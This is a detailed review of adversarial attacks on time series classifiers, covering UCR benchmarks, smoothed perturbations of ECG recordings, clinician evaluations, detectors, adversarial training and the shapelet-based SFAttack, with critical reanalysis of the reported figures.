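Those attack rankings all come from images. The first broad evidence for time series dates from 2019, when Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked a residual network on 85 datasets from the UCR archive. They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset, using the archive's training/test split, then ran FGSM and BIM on the test series with ε = 0.1. They chose this value by rule of thumb, following the image papers. Most UCR series are z-normalised, so an ε of 0.1 limits the change at each time step to about a tenth of a standard deviation.

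FGSM lowered accuracy by 43.2% on average and BIM by 56.89%. These are almost certainly percentage points rather than shares of the original accuracy, because the drops on the Beef dataset, 56.7% and 66.7%, equal 17 and 20 of its 30 test series. BIM was reliably the stronger attack, with a p-value of at most 10⁻¹⁵ on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two methods dataset by dataset.

Both attacks raised the loss for the class the network had predicted, without using the true labels, so they could accidentally correct a prediction that was already wrong. This may help explain why DiatomSizeReduction was the only dataset on which the attacks did not lower accuracy. The network had overfitted its very small training set and had only 30% accuracy before the attacks, so most of its predictions were already wrong.

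### Coffee, ham, beef and engine noise

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues picked several datasets where someone might have a reason to fool the classifier. Three contain food spectra, and an attacker would alter the recorded spectrum rather than the food.

| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Fall under FGSM (points) | Fall under BIM (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Robusta or Arabica beans | 50 | not given |
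| Ham | Spanish or French dry-cured ham | not given | 59 |
| Beef | pure beef, or beef mixed with offal | 56.7 | 66.7 |
| FordA | whether engine noise points to a certain fault | 57.9 | 70.2 |
| SmallKitchenAppliances | kettle, microwave or toaster | 38.4 | 57 |

On Coffee, accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, and on Ham from 80% to 21%. Both datasets have two classes, so random guessing would score about 50%. Random noise strong enough to drown out the signal would also leave the Ham classifier near 50%. At 21%, reversing the classifier's answers would give 79% accuracy, almost the same as before the attack. The perturbation moved most of the series into the opposite class rather than hiding the information that distinguishes the classes.

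Ismail Fawaz and colleagues also varied ε on FordA, a dataset in which each series has 500 measurements of engine noise. As ε grew, BIM reduced accuracy almost to zero, while FGSM stopped fooling the network. The researchers attribute FGSM's failure to its adding the full ε at every point, whether or not the change helps to alter the label.

That is right, but the other half of the trouble is FGSM's single step. Suppose that along the direction it picks, the correct class's logit leads the other by

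$$1 - 12\varepsilon + 20\varepsilon^2$$

The lead reaches zero at ε = 0.1, falls to a minimum of −0.8 at ε = 0.3, and returns to zero at ε = 0.5. FGSM therefore succeeds with budgets between 0.1 and 0.5 and fails with larger ones, even though they still allow the perturbation that worked at 0.3. BIM stops near 0.3, where the gradient changes sign, so a larger budget does not make it fail.

### Transfer to a second network

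The same perturbed series also fooled a fully convolutional network that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had trained on the same data. Its accuracy fell by 38.2% on the FGSM series and 42.8% on the BIM series, although neither attack had used the network's gradients.

BIM's lead over FGSM shrank from 13.7 points on the residual network to 4.6 on the second network. So about two thirds of the gain from BIM's extra iterations was specific to the residual network, which supplied the gradients.

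The paper calls this a black-box attack, but the term fits only loosely because the two networks shared a training set, filter lengths of 8, 5 and 3, and global average pooling. An attacker who had to guess the architecture and collect separate training data would probably do worse.

### Why some datasets resisted

The six datasets that were hardest to attack included CBF, Two_Patterns and synthetic_control, which make up half of the archive's simulated datasets. ItalyPowerDemand, which has the shortest series in the archive at 24 steps, was the second hardest for both attacks. Its classifier distinguishes winter days from summer days, and on the series that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues show, the attacks needed an ε of at least 0.3 to succeed.

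The paper suggests why simulated datasets and datasets of short series may be harder to attack. People designed the simulated datasets to have visibly different classes, so changes too small to see may not be enough to alter the predicted label. A short series gives the attacker fewer points to change.

The argument from length holds only if the derivative per step stays about the same as series get longer, and this network's global average pooling undermines that assumption. ItalyPowerDemand may instead be hard to attack because winter and summer demand differ by much more than a tenth of a standard deviation.

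Half of the simulated datasets were not among the six hardest, which weakens the explanation based on simulated data. The three that were are also fairly short, with 60 steps for synthetic_control and 128 for the other two, so this explanation overlaps with the one based on length. Noise is a third possible explanation. The formula behind CBF adds random noise to three simple shapes, and a network trained on such data has to learn to ignore small fluctuations.

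CBF series come from a formula, so an experiment could separate the effects of length and noise by generating them with 1,000 time steps, or with less noise, and repeating the attack.

### Multidimensional scaling

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues also plotted the series with multidimensional scaling to show how an attack moved them, which accuracy alone doesn't show. This method takes the distances between pairs of series and places each series as a point on a plane, so that the distances between points match the original distances as closely as possible.

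They did not use distances between the raw series, because these separate the classes poorly. The attack would also barely change these distances, since FGSM with ε = 0.1 changes a z-normalised series by only a tenth of its L2 norm.

The distances came from the network's features. The last convolutional layer has 128 filters, and pooling averages each filter's output into one number, so every input becomes a list of 128 numbers. Each logit is a weighted sum of these numbers, so the boundary between any two classes is flat in this 128-dimensional space.

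The method then looks for the points x₁, …, x_N on the plane that minimise a quantity called stress:

$$\text{Stress} = \left(\frac{\sum_{i,j}\big(d_{ij} - \|x_i - x_j\|\big)^2}{\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}^2}\right)^{1/2}$$

Here d is the Euclidean distance between two lists of 128 numbers. A plane can show the distances among any three series exactly, but not among four series that are all at distance 1 from one another. The best layout for those four is a square with sides of about 0.85 and diagonals of about 1.21, which gives a stress of 0.17. A plot of a whole test set and its attacked copies can only approximate the distances, and the paper includes a warning against reading too much into the plots.

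On the Ham plot, the series attacked with BIM moved towards the other class. On the Coffee plot, the series attacked with FGSM moved to the border between the two classes, which is consistent with an accuracy of 50%. Movement in this direction is expected, because the logits depend on the input only through the 128 averages, so a series cannot change its label without crossing the boundary in that space. The plots add a rough idea of where the attacked series end up.

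The plots cannot show which parts of a series the network relies on, because each filter's output has been averaged over time. If a filter's output over four steps is (0, 0, 6, 0) for one series and (6, 0, 0, 0) for another, the average is 1.5 for both. Perturbations at opposite ends of a series could therefore move its point in exactly the same way.

### Networks trained to make perturbations

FGSM and BIM compute the perturbation for each series from scratch. In *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019) instead trained a second network, a generator, to turn a series into an attacked version of itself. The generator receives the series and the gradient of the target class's probability. Its training loss has two parts: the squared difference between the attacked and original series, multiplied by a weight β, and a term that compares the classifier's output for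 the attacked series with an edited copy of its output for the original.

To make the edited copy, they set the target class's probability to 1.5 times the highest one and rescale the list to sum to 1. In the smartwatch example, with running as the target, the probabilities of 0.64 for walking and 0.24 for running become 0.37 and 0.56. The generator only has to make running modestly more probable than walking, which should keep the perturbation smaller than if it had to make the classifier certain of running.

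This approach also works on classifiers that have no gradients, such as nearest-neighbour classification with dynamic time warping. That classifier gives a series the label of the most similar training series, allowing for stretches in time when it compares them. Karim and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce the classifier's outputs, trained the generator against that network, and then tested the perturbed series on the original classifier.

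Attacks on 42 UCR datasets produced adversarial examples for all of them. The white-box attack on a fully convolutional network produced the most, including 796 on FordA, compared with 103 for the black-box attack. The counts depend heavily on the target class. On Trace, the white-box attack produced one adversarial example when the target was class 1 and 37 when it was class 2.

These perturbations have no size limit, so the counts are not comparable with the results at ε = 0.1, where FGSM has a mean squared change of 0.01. The white-box perturbations had an average mean squared change of 0.091 on FordA, or typically 0.3 per step, and 0.208 on ItalyPowerDemand, or nearly 0.46 per step. This different attack on a different network made larger changes to ItalyPowerDemand, which has the shortest series, than to FordA, which gives some support to the view that ItalyPowerDemand is hard to attack.

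Karim and colleagues conclude that the convolutional network is more vulnerable than the nearest-neighbour classifier. This holds when the attacker can read the network's gradients, but in the black-box setting they count fewer adversarial examples for the convolutional network on most datasets.

*Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series* (Harford, Karim and Darabi, 2020) extended the method to 18 datasets with several channels. On BasicMotions, the smartwatch dataset, the white-box attack on the convolutional network found 14 adversarial examples, and the three other combinations of attack and classifier found between two and four. The number of adversarial examples is hard to interpret without the size of the changes. On the Cricket dataset, the black-box attack on the convolutional network found one example, with a mean squared change of 3.05, or about 1.75 per value, while the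 white-box attack found 15 with a typical change of 0.29.

### GENADA and current architectures

The latest generator in this line is GENADA, which Baronov and colleagues published in August 2026. It needs no gradient as an input. If G(x) is the generator's output for a series x, the perturbation during training is

$$\delta = \varepsilon \tanh(G(x))$$

The output of tanh lies between −1 and 1, so no change exceeds ε. Training adjusts the generator to lower the classifier's loss for the opposite label, so the method works only with two classes. After training, the sign function replaces tanh, and every value moves by the full ε. The map of a single-step GENADA perturbation is therefore as flat as FGSM's.

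Training the generator still requires the classifier's gradients. A second version avoids most of these gradient computations by running an iterative attack once, storing its perturbations, and training the generator to copy them. On two classifiers for the Strawberry dataset, the generator did better than the attack it was trained to copy, although a perfect copy would only have matched it.

For comparison, Baronov and colleagues used gradient attacks on newer classifiers: an LSTM, ResCNN (a convolutional network with shortcut connections), and PatchTST, which cuts a series into patches and relates them through attention. Each cell in the table gives the share of test series whose predicted label changed, first under FGSM and then under iterative FGSM (another name for BIM) with ten steps.

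| Dataset | LSTM | PatchTST | ResCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | 36% / 11% | 38% / 67% | 38% / 89% |
| GunPoint | 53% / 82% | 88% / 97% | 6% / 99% |
| Strawberry | 82% / 87% | 63% / 89% | 23% / 97% |

FGSM averaged 48% over the nine cells, and the iterative attack averaged 80%. The single-step and iterative versions of GENADA averaged 71% and 74%. The generators' advantage is speed, since a trained one needs only forward passes, with no backpropagation through the classifier.

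These rates do not show that newer architectures are more fragile than the 2019 network, because the budget was between 0.3 and 0.4, three to four times as large as in the first study, and the comparison covers only three datasets. The results for ResCNN on GunPoint resemble the earlier FordA results. With a large ε, FGSM changed 6% of the labels and the iterative attack changed 99%.

The LSTM on PowerCons is the exception, because there the iterative attack did worse than the single step. Iterative GENADA changed 67% of the labels on the same model with a budget in the same range, so many perturbations fool it and the gradient attack failed to find them. The 11% is therefore not evidence that the classifier is robust.

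Baronov and colleagues name PGD as a strong attack but compare GENADA only with the two forms of FGSM. For a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification*, Kroll (2025) ran FGSM, BIM and PGD with ε = 0.1 on 128 UCR datasets. The attacks targeted three models that learn features from unlabelled series and pass them to a support vector machine, which assigns the labels. The most robust model, TS2Vec, lost at most 8% of its accuracy. Kroll credits its training method, which matches features of the same time step across differently cropped and masked copies of a series.

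This contrasts sharply with the fall of nearly 57 points in 2019, and the difference may be partly real. But the results for another model, TS-TCC, give reason for doubt. BIM was the weakest attack on it, weaker even than single-step FGSM. PGD, which differs from BIM only in its random start, did more damage. This suggests that the gradient at the original series was a poor guide, in which case some of the apparent robustness reflects a weak attack rather than a robust model. Running the attacks with no limit on ε would be an easy check.

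High success rates can also come from conspicuous perturbations. In *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025) ran iterative FGSM against four architectures on six UCR datasets. The average damage was 0.86, measured as 1 minus the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that allows for unequal class sizes. However, their version has no clipping and generally ran for at least 40 steps of 0.005 to 0.05 each, enough to move a value by 0.2 to 2 standard deviations.

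They also trained a detector to tell attacked series from clean ones. On the plain attack, the detector's error (again 1 minus F1) was 0.24. When they added the detector's loss to the attack's objective, that error rose to 0.88, while the damage to the classifier fell only to 0.74. An attacker who knows what the detector responds to can therefore avoid most detection, though the attack does moderately less damage.

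A detector can catch the standard attacks without any knowledge of the classifier. In *ReLATE+*, Kocal, Gungor and colleagues (2025) compared the frequency content of incoming series with that of clean training data. They tested seven attacks on six multivariate datasets, using ε = 0.1 for the attacks that have that setting. The detector correctly flagged 40 of the 42 combinations of attack and dataset as fully attacked. Both misses were with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction. On one dataset, BasicMotions, the detector's Fourier component wrongly marked every clean recording as attacked.

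## Heart recordings and the need for smooth perturbations

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as voltage over time. A normal beat has a small P wave, then a tall, narrow spike called the QRS complex, then a broader T wave. The top of the spike is the R peak, and the time between successive R peaks is the R-R interval. In atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder, the intervals become irregular and the P waves disappear. Doctors read ECGs every day and know what a heartbeat can look like, so a perturbation must keep the trace realistic to escape their notice.

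### Why PGD produces square waves

Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, found that PGD perturbs an ECG with square waves, which no heart produces. This happens partly because the sign operation moves every value by the same amount at each iteration.

Neighbouring derivatives also often share a sign. The recordings have 300 measurements per second, so adjacent values are about 3 milliseconds apart and fall within almost the same filter windows in a convolutional network. The perturbation therefore moves whole runs of neighbouring values up or down together.

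Han and colleagues ran PGD for 20 iterations with a step size of 1 and a limit of 10. If the derivative at a measurement keeps the same sign, the perturbation there reaches the limit after 10 iterations and stays there. A run of such measurements with the same sign forms a plateau at +10 or −10, and the perturbation jumps by 20 where the sign changes from one measurement to the next. On the nearly flat line between beats, this looks like a square wave.

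### Smoothing inside the attack

Blurring a finished PGD perturbation would remove the sharp edges, but it might also remove whatever fooled the network. Han and colleagues put the blurring inside the attack instead. Their attack adjusts a hidden perturbation θ and adds only a smoothed version of it to the recording:

$$x_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = x + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \theta \circledast K(s_m, \sigma_m)$$

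The symbol ⊛ stands for convolution, which here replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. K(s, σ) is a Gaussian kernel, a list of s weights that follow a bell curve and add up to 1. At distance j from the centre, the weight is

$$K_j = \frac{e^{-j^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_k e^{-k^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

They used five kernels, with 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19 weights and values of σ from 1 to 10. The widest covers about 63 milliseconds. The attack then runs PGD on θ rather than on the recording:

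$$\theta_{i+1} = \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\big(\theta_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\theta J(x_{\text{adv}}(\theta_i), y))\big)$$

The smooth attack starts from an ordinary PGD perturbation and runs for 40 more iterations. θ can still be a square wave, because averaging smooths it before it is added to the recording. A jump from −10 to +10 in θ becomes a ramp over 19 time steps, and neighbouring values of the added perturbation never differ by more than about 3.3. Since the averaging weights add up to 1, the added perturbation also stays within ε.

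Smoothing rules out some perturbations. If θ alternates between +10 and −10 at every time step, the kernels shrink it to about ±0.4. An attack that needs such rapid changes to fool the network will fail.

The data came from the 2017 PhysioNet challenge, which released 8,528 single-lead recordings lasting 9 to about 60 seconds, labelled as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythm or noise. Han and colleagues trained a 13-layer convolutional network on 90% of the recordings. On the remaining 10%, its accuracy averaged 88% across the three rhythm classes. The smoothed attack still changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. For recordings of atrial fibrillation, only a change to "normal" counted as a success, because a missed case can lead to a stroke.

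### What two clinicians noticed

Two specialists, one of them in cardiac electrophysiology, compared 250 attacked recordings with their originals and judged, on average, that 246.5 of the pairs belonged to the same class. The attack therefore barely changed the medical content, which most time series studies cannot check as well.

In another test, the specialists looked at 100 pairs of traces and had to pick the attacked trace in each. They were right 95% of the time with ordinary PGD and 62% with the smoothed attack. Guessing would give 50%.

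The electrophysiologist picked out the smoothed example in 65 of 100 pairs, and someone guessing would do that well only about twice in 1,000 attempts. Han and colleagues' description of the smoothed examples as indistinguishable from the originals is therefore slightly too strong. The perturbations are hard to see, but an expert who knows that one trace in each pair is false can still find some of them.

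### Resampling around an adversarial example

Han and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples are isolated points that a little measurement noise would destroy. They took one adversarial example, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5, smoothed the whole perturbation again and clipped it to the budget. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the network misclassified every result. Across the test set, adding noise still produced adversarial examples for 87.6% of the recordings on which the attack had worked.

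They also spliced the new traces wherever two crossed, joining the left part of one to the right part of the other, and the network misclassified these hybrids too. Finally, they made 1,000 more traces by drawing a random value at each time step from between the lowest and highest of the earlier 1,000 and smoothing the result. The network misclassified all of them.

So these adversarial examples fill a region rather than isolated points. This is not very surprising, because the kernels reduce the noise from a standard deviation of 5 to about 1.5, and the effects of random changes on the logits mostly cancel. If slight noise doesn't change a network's prediction for a clean recording, it probably won't change the prediction for an adversarial one either.

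As with PGD runs from different random starts, many different perturbations would fool the classifier, so the details in a map of any one of them may mean nothing.

### A penalty on roughness

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *ECGadv*, took a different route to smoothness on the same PhysioNet data. They started from the Carlini-Wagner attack and replaced its L2 penalty with the variance of the successive differences of δ:

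$$d_{\text{smooth}}(\delta) = \mathrm{var}(\delta_i - \delta_{i-1}), \quad i = 2, \dots, n$$

The penalty is higher for sharper edges, but it doesn't depend on how long a perturbation lasts. In a long series of n time steps, a single spike of height 1 rises by 1 and falls by 1, so its penalty is about 2/n. A plateau of height 1 has the same two edges and therefore the same penalty, however long it lasts. If the plateau instead rises over ten time steps and falls over another ten, the penalty drops to about 0.2/n.

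According to the paper, a perturbation with a score of zero must be constant, but any straight line also scores zero because its differences are all equal. The score therefore does not penalise a slow drift across the whole recording. The attack does keep the perturbed series at mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a classifier's normalisation step can't remove the perturbation.

The Gaussian kernels make rapid changes nearly impossible, whereas this penalty only discourages them. With no fixed limit on size, the attack can make whatever changes are needed to succeed. Its success rate against a 34-layer residual network was between 99.7% and 100% for every combination of original and target class. The L2 version reached between 95% and 100%. These rates can't be compared with the 74% of Han and colleagues, because their attack limited the size of the perturbation.

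The L2 example that Chen, Huang and colleagues show has small consecutive peaks in several places, which are almost impossible in a real rhythm. To test whether people see the difference, they recruited 57 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers without medical training. For each comparison, five workers saw an original trace with a smooth and an L2 attacked version, and chose the one closer to the original. Most chose the smooth version in 81.34% of the comparisons.

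Adding a small L2 term to the smoothness penalty did not help. Raters preferred the purely smooth version in 59.67% of its comparisons with the combined one. But they only chose the better of two imitations, so the study doesn't show whether either would go unnoticed.

### Three cardiologists and the wave valleys

Chen, Huang and colleagues also asked three cardiologists to classify 48 traces in random order: 12 originals and three attacked versions of each, one made with each penalty (L2, smooth and combined). Every cardiologist gave every attacked trace the class that the dataset assigned to its original. The only disagreement with the dataset's labels was over an original labelled atrial fibrillation, which one cardiologist read as another rhythm.

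This result holds for the L2 versions too, so it is not evidence that perturbations need to be smooth. The perturbations were also visible. The cardiologists thought they might be instrument noise, which suggests that they noticed the perturbations and judged them harmless.

The paper suggests that the cardiologists' readings may have stayed the same because most of the perturbations fell in the "wave valley", the low stretches between peaks, while the cardiologists judged the rhythm by the intervals between peaks. This explanation concerns only the cardiologists' behaviour, and the paper gives no measurement of where the perturbations fell, so it isn't evidence that the network relies on the valleys.

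Even if the location is right, there are more ordinary explanations for it. At 75 beats a minute, each beat lasts 0.8 seconds, and the QRS complex takes up about 0.1 seconds of that. A perturbation spread evenly over the recording would therefore put about seven eighths of its energy outside the QRS complex. It would also be easier to see there, because a wobble of a given height stands out more on a flat line than on a steep spike.

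The penalty itself may also keep the attack from changing the R-R intervals. To change an interval, an attack has to move a peak, which requires large, abrupt changes to several values. Both the L2 norm and the smoothness penalty are high for such changes, so the attack would probably alter something else even if the network relied only on the intervals.

The valleys also contain medical information, because the P wave lies in the low stretch before each spike. Han and colleagues list the R-R interval and the shape of the P wave among the coarse features that people use to read an ECG. A perturbation in the valleys could be imitating or hiding a sign that cardiologists also use.

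Three measurements would turn the remark into evidence about the model:

- **Location.** A beat detector marks the waves in each recording, and the share of the perturbation's squared size in the valleys is divided by their share of the time. A ratio near 1 means that the attack has no preference. The ratio should be compared with that for an untrained network, since the penalty alone could produce a preference.
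- **Sensitivity.** The same attack runs twice with the same budget, once only in the valleys and once only around the peaks. If it succeeds far more often in the valleys, the output is more sensitive there.
- **Reliance.** With no attack at all, the valleys of a recording are replaced with valleys from another class while the R peaks stay where they are. In a second version, the intervals change and the shapes of the waves stay the same. If the prediction follows the valleys and ignores the intervals, the network depends on the valleys.

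Only the last of these tests what the network uses, and *ECGadv* reports none of them.

Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, used the smoothed attack of Han and colleagues on a residual network classifying recordings from PTB-XL, a public ECG dataset. The attack lowered the network's F1 score from 0.796 to 0.532. It lowered the score of another version, which had a mask meant to confine the network to the P, QRS and T waves, from 0.772 to 0.533.

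The mask made no difference, though it should have helped if the weakness lay in the stretches between the waves. This suggests that a smooth attack can do all its damage inside the waves. It doesn't show whether the same is true of *ECGadv*, because the data and the penalty are different, and a network trained with a mask may learn to use different features from one trained without. The evidence is also weak because the paper is short and doesn't explain how the mask was built.

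### Smooth attacks on other series

ECGs are not the only series on which standard attacks leave visible marks. Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Time series adversarial attacks*, found that BIM often produces a sawtooth between −ε and +ε on the UCR datasets. Their smooth gradient method searches for the perturbation r that minimises

$$-\mu\, D_{KL}\big(f(x), f(x+r)\big) + \alpha\,\|r\|_2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{T-1} |r_i - r_{i+1}|$$

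The first term rewards a large change in the predicted probabilities, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The second keeps the perturbation small, and the third sums the absolute differences between neighbouring values.

When the penalty uses absolute differences instead of their variance, a rise of 1 adds 1 to the penalty whether it happens in one time step or over ten. The penalty therefore discourages a sawtooth, which rises and falls repeatedly, but it penalizes a single sharp edge no more than a gradual rise of the same height. On an ECG, it might not get rid of square waves.

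On 128 UCR datasets, the smooth method fooled the InceptionTime network about as often as BIM did, with a smaller L2 norm on most datasets. Without the smoothness term, the same attack did better on almost all the datasets. The L2 norm is evidently a poor guide to visibility. In one example from the Beef dataset, the smooth perturbation had the largest L2 norm of all those compared, but it was the only one Pialla and colleagues could not see in the plot.

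They also trained a small convolutional network to tell attacked series from clean ones. It was right 62% of the time for BIM and 54.5% for the smooth method, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures may be low because the detector was weak. Kocal and colleagues' frequency-based detector caught nearly every standard attack, though it was tested on other datasets.

A harder problem is that few people can look at a food spectrum and say whether its class has changed. In place of a clinician, Pialla and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier with dynamic time warping. On most of the datasets they checked, it usually gave the attacked series the same class as the original. On three, it put all the attacked series into a single class, and they concluded that the true class of these series had changed. That doesn't follow, because the nearest-neighbour classifier can be fooled too,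 as Karim and colleagues had shown, and it would be odd for every series in a dataset to become a genuine member of one class.

### ECG robustness since 2024

A smoothed perturbation with budget ε is also a permitted PGD perturbation with the same budget, so training a network against PGD should protect it against smoothed attacks as well. In *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, Wiedeman and Wang (2024) used the PhysioNet data and averaged the outputs of three networks with the same architecture as Han and colleagues' network. They gave some of these ensembles extra training on PGD examples with ε = 10. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

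| Ensemble | No attack | PGD, ε = 10 | Smoothed, ε = 10 | PGD, ε = 50 | Smoothed, ε = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.8 | 66.8 | 68.9 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| With PGD training | 83.4 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 53.3 | 59.2 |

PGD training also made the classifier more robust to the smoothed attack, and here it barely lowered accuracy on clean recordings. On a 12-lead dataset with nine classes, however, it lowered accuracy on clean recordings from 80% to 58%.

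The ordinary ensemble looks much more robust at ε = 10 than the single network from 2019, which changed its diagnosis on 74% of the recordings it had got right. Wiedeman and Wang attribute this to the difficulty of fooling several networks at once. That is probably part of the reason, but their attack was also weaker. It ran for 20 iterations and switched to another network at each one, so each network guided only about seven iterations.

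Their 12-lead results contain another sign that the attacks were weak. At the smallest budget, the ordinary ensemble kept 33% accuracy under PGD and 29% under the smoothed attack. PGD could have produced any of the smoothed perturbations, so a perfect PGD attack would have lowered accuracy at least as much, and PGD must have missed perturbations that the smoothed attack found.

Training on smooth perturbations alone does not protect against PGD. In the 2025 preprint *SCAR*, Jia and Liao trained one ECG network on PGD examples and another on a smooth perturbation of their own design. The PGD-trained network had 90.2% robustness against the smooth perturbation. The network trained on the smooth perturbation had 2.98% robustness against PGD, no better than the 4.1% of a network with no defence. In earlier work, Pialla and colleagues added smooth adversarial examples to the training data, and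 their smooth attack then failed on every test series in 72 of the 128 datasets. However, they report no test of the retrained networks against a rougher attack.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2024) combined adversarial training with a new architecture. On single heartbeats from the MIT-BIH dataset, the network's accuracy was 92% without an attack. At ε = 0.3, it was 78% under the smoothed attack and 23% under PGD, so testing only with smooth perturbations would have greatly overstated the network's robustness.

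Their results on the 12-lead data need more caution. With ε = 0.01, PGD left the accuracy unchanged at 84.9%, while a variant of iterative FGSM with momentum reduced it to 61.3% with the same budget. The smoothed attack failed when its budget grew to 0.1, because accuracy rose to 86.4%, which is higher than with no attack.

The network's architecture may explain this. Each unit in its last layers outputs the largest absolute difference between its inputs and its weights, plus a constant. Only the input with the largest difference affects the result, so the derivatives for all the others are zero, and a gradient attack gets little information about which changes would work. The paper's main robustness score for this dataset, 83%, was measured with PGD, a gradient attack, so it is probably too high.

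Smooth perturbations have also been used to generate training data. In *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Yang, Peracchio and colleagues (2025) aimed to detect weak pumping of the heart in children at hospitals with few recordings. They reused the five Gaussian kernels from 2019 and trained on perturbed versions of the recordings the model was least certain about. Because perturbing the raw signal often gives implausible waveforms, they also perturbed a compressed representation of the ECG and decoded the result into a signal.

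Perturbations can also enter an ECG without an attacker. *ECGGuard* (2026) concerns watermarks, hidden marks that a neural network embeds in a recording. A watermark is a small structured perturbation, and the paper argues that it may alter features that a classifier depends on even when the signal-to-noise ratio is high. It therefore calls for testing classifiers on watermarked recordings, with particular attention to rare arrhythmias.

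## Perturbations confined to chosen segments and frequencies

The smooth attacks on heart recordings limit how abruptly a perturbation can change, but they let it fall anywhere in the series. Gu and colleagues' shapelet-based frequency-domain attack (SFAttack) puts most of the perturbation into one segment chosen in advance and filters out the perturbation's low-frequency components. Any map of such a perturbation therefore reflects the attacker's choice of segment as well as the classifier.

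### Shapelets

A shapelet is a stretch of a series whose shape separates the classes better than any other stretch. Ye and Keogh (2009) introduced shapelets in *Time Series Shapelets* to classify series and explain the result. In one example, they used recordings of actors' hand movements with and without a gun. The shapelet is a small dip in the series without a gun, which occurs because an actor with an empty hand lets it drop to her side, where it swings slightly too far. An actor with a gun lowers her hand more carefully, feeling for the holster, so there is no dip. Checking for this dip alone classified 93.3% of the test series correctly, against 91.3% for a nearest-neighbour method that compares whole series.

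To measure how well a shapelet matches a series, the method slides it along the series and takes the smallest Euclidean distance at any position. A threshold on this distance then divides the training series into a near group and a far group. Information gain measures how much less mixed these groups are than the whole set D:

$$\text{Gain} = I(D) - \frac{n_1}{n} I(D_1) - \frac{n_2}{n} I(D_2), \qquad I = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

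Here I is the entropy of a group, which is zero if all its members belong to one class, and p is the share of each class. In an example from Ye and Keogh, six series belong to class A and four to class B, so the entropy is 0.673. A candidate puts five series of class A in the near group and the other five series in the far group. The near group has zero entropy and the far group 0.500, so the gain is 0.673 − 0.5 × 0.500 = 0.423, compared with 0.673 for a perfect split.

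The search tries every stretch of every training series within a range of lengths. A dataset of 200 series with 275 steps each has almost 7.5 million candidates, and a brute-force search takes about three days. Ye and Keogh made it much faster by abandoning a candidate as soon as it could no longer beat the best one found.

The search for shapelets uses the series and their labels but not the classifier under attack, so a shapelet is a property of the data. A neural network trained on the same data may use a different feature or several features.

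### Slow and fast parts of a perturbation

SFAttack's second restriction uses the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a perturbation p of T steps as a weighted sum of T cosine waves. The weight of wave k is

$$w_k = d_k \sum_{n=0}^{T-1} p_n \cos\left(\frac{\pi(2n+1)k}{2T}\right), \qquad d_0 = \sqrt{1/T},\quad d_k = \sqrt{2/T} \text{ for } k > 0$$

Wave 0 is constant, and wave k goes through k half-cycles over the series, so a higher k means faster oscillation. With these factors, the squared weights add up to the perturbation's squared L2 norm.

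For example, the perturbation (0, 1, 1, 0) has the weights (1, 0, −1, 0). A constant shift and a faster wave each account for half of its squared size. Setting the first weight to zero and reversing the transform gives (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5).

The original perturbation changed only the two middle steps, but the filtered one changes all four. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) also deals with this problem. Small edits to a few frequencies can produce large spikes in the time domain, so its attack adjusts the strength of the edit to keep the resulting change within the budget. In a long series, the changes a high-pass filter makes outside the segment are mostly near the segment's edges.

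### How SFAttack works

At each iteration, SFAttack splits the input gradient into the part on the shapelet, g_S, and the part on the remaining steps, g_R. It rescales the two parts separately and combines them:

$$p = \frac{g_S}{\|g_S\|_2} + 0.1\,\frac{g_R}{\|g_R\|_2}$$

It then removes the slowest quarter of the cosine waves, leaving only those with a period of about eight steps or less. Finally, it rescales the result to its previous L2 norm and adds a small multiple of it to the series. Gu and colleagues use ten iterations.

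The attack also has its own loss. It finds the series most similar to the input among those outside the correct class, then raises the probability of that series' class instead of lowering the probability of the correct class. This should need a smaller change than moving towards an arbitrary wrong class.

Rescaling the two parts separately fixes how the perturbation is divided between them. Before filtering, the shapelet part has a squared size of 1 and the rest has 0.01, so 99% of each step's squared size lies on the shapelet. This would be true even if the gradient were a thousand times smaller on the shapelet than elsewhere, in which case the concentration in a perturbation map would come entirely from the formula.

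### Results on three datasets

Gu and colleagues attacked three classifiers: a temporal convolutional network (TCN), InceptionTime and MiniRocket. MiniRocket applies fixed convolutional filters and passes the share of positive outputs from each filter to a linear classifier. That share changes in jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Gu and colleagues do not explain how they obtained a useful gradient for the attack.

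The datasets contain heartbeats (ECG), hand gestures (UWave) and speech sounds (Phoneme). The table compares SFAttack with PGD, which had the highest average success rate of the six other attacks.

| Dataset | Classifier | Success, SFAttack | Success, PGD | L2 size, SFAttack | L2 size, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | TCN | 83.5% | 84.6% | 10.3 | 13.3 |
| ECG | InceptionTime | 82.6% | 84.1% | 13.3 | 14.8 |
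| ECG | MiniRocket | 84.6% | 80.4% | 14.2 | 17.3 |
| UWave | TCN | 75.6% | 70.3% | 14.4 | 18.1 |
| UWave | InceptionTime | 75.4% | 76.2% | 13.6 | 17.8 |
| UWave | MiniRocket | 74.9% | 72.6% | 15.3 | 23.8 |
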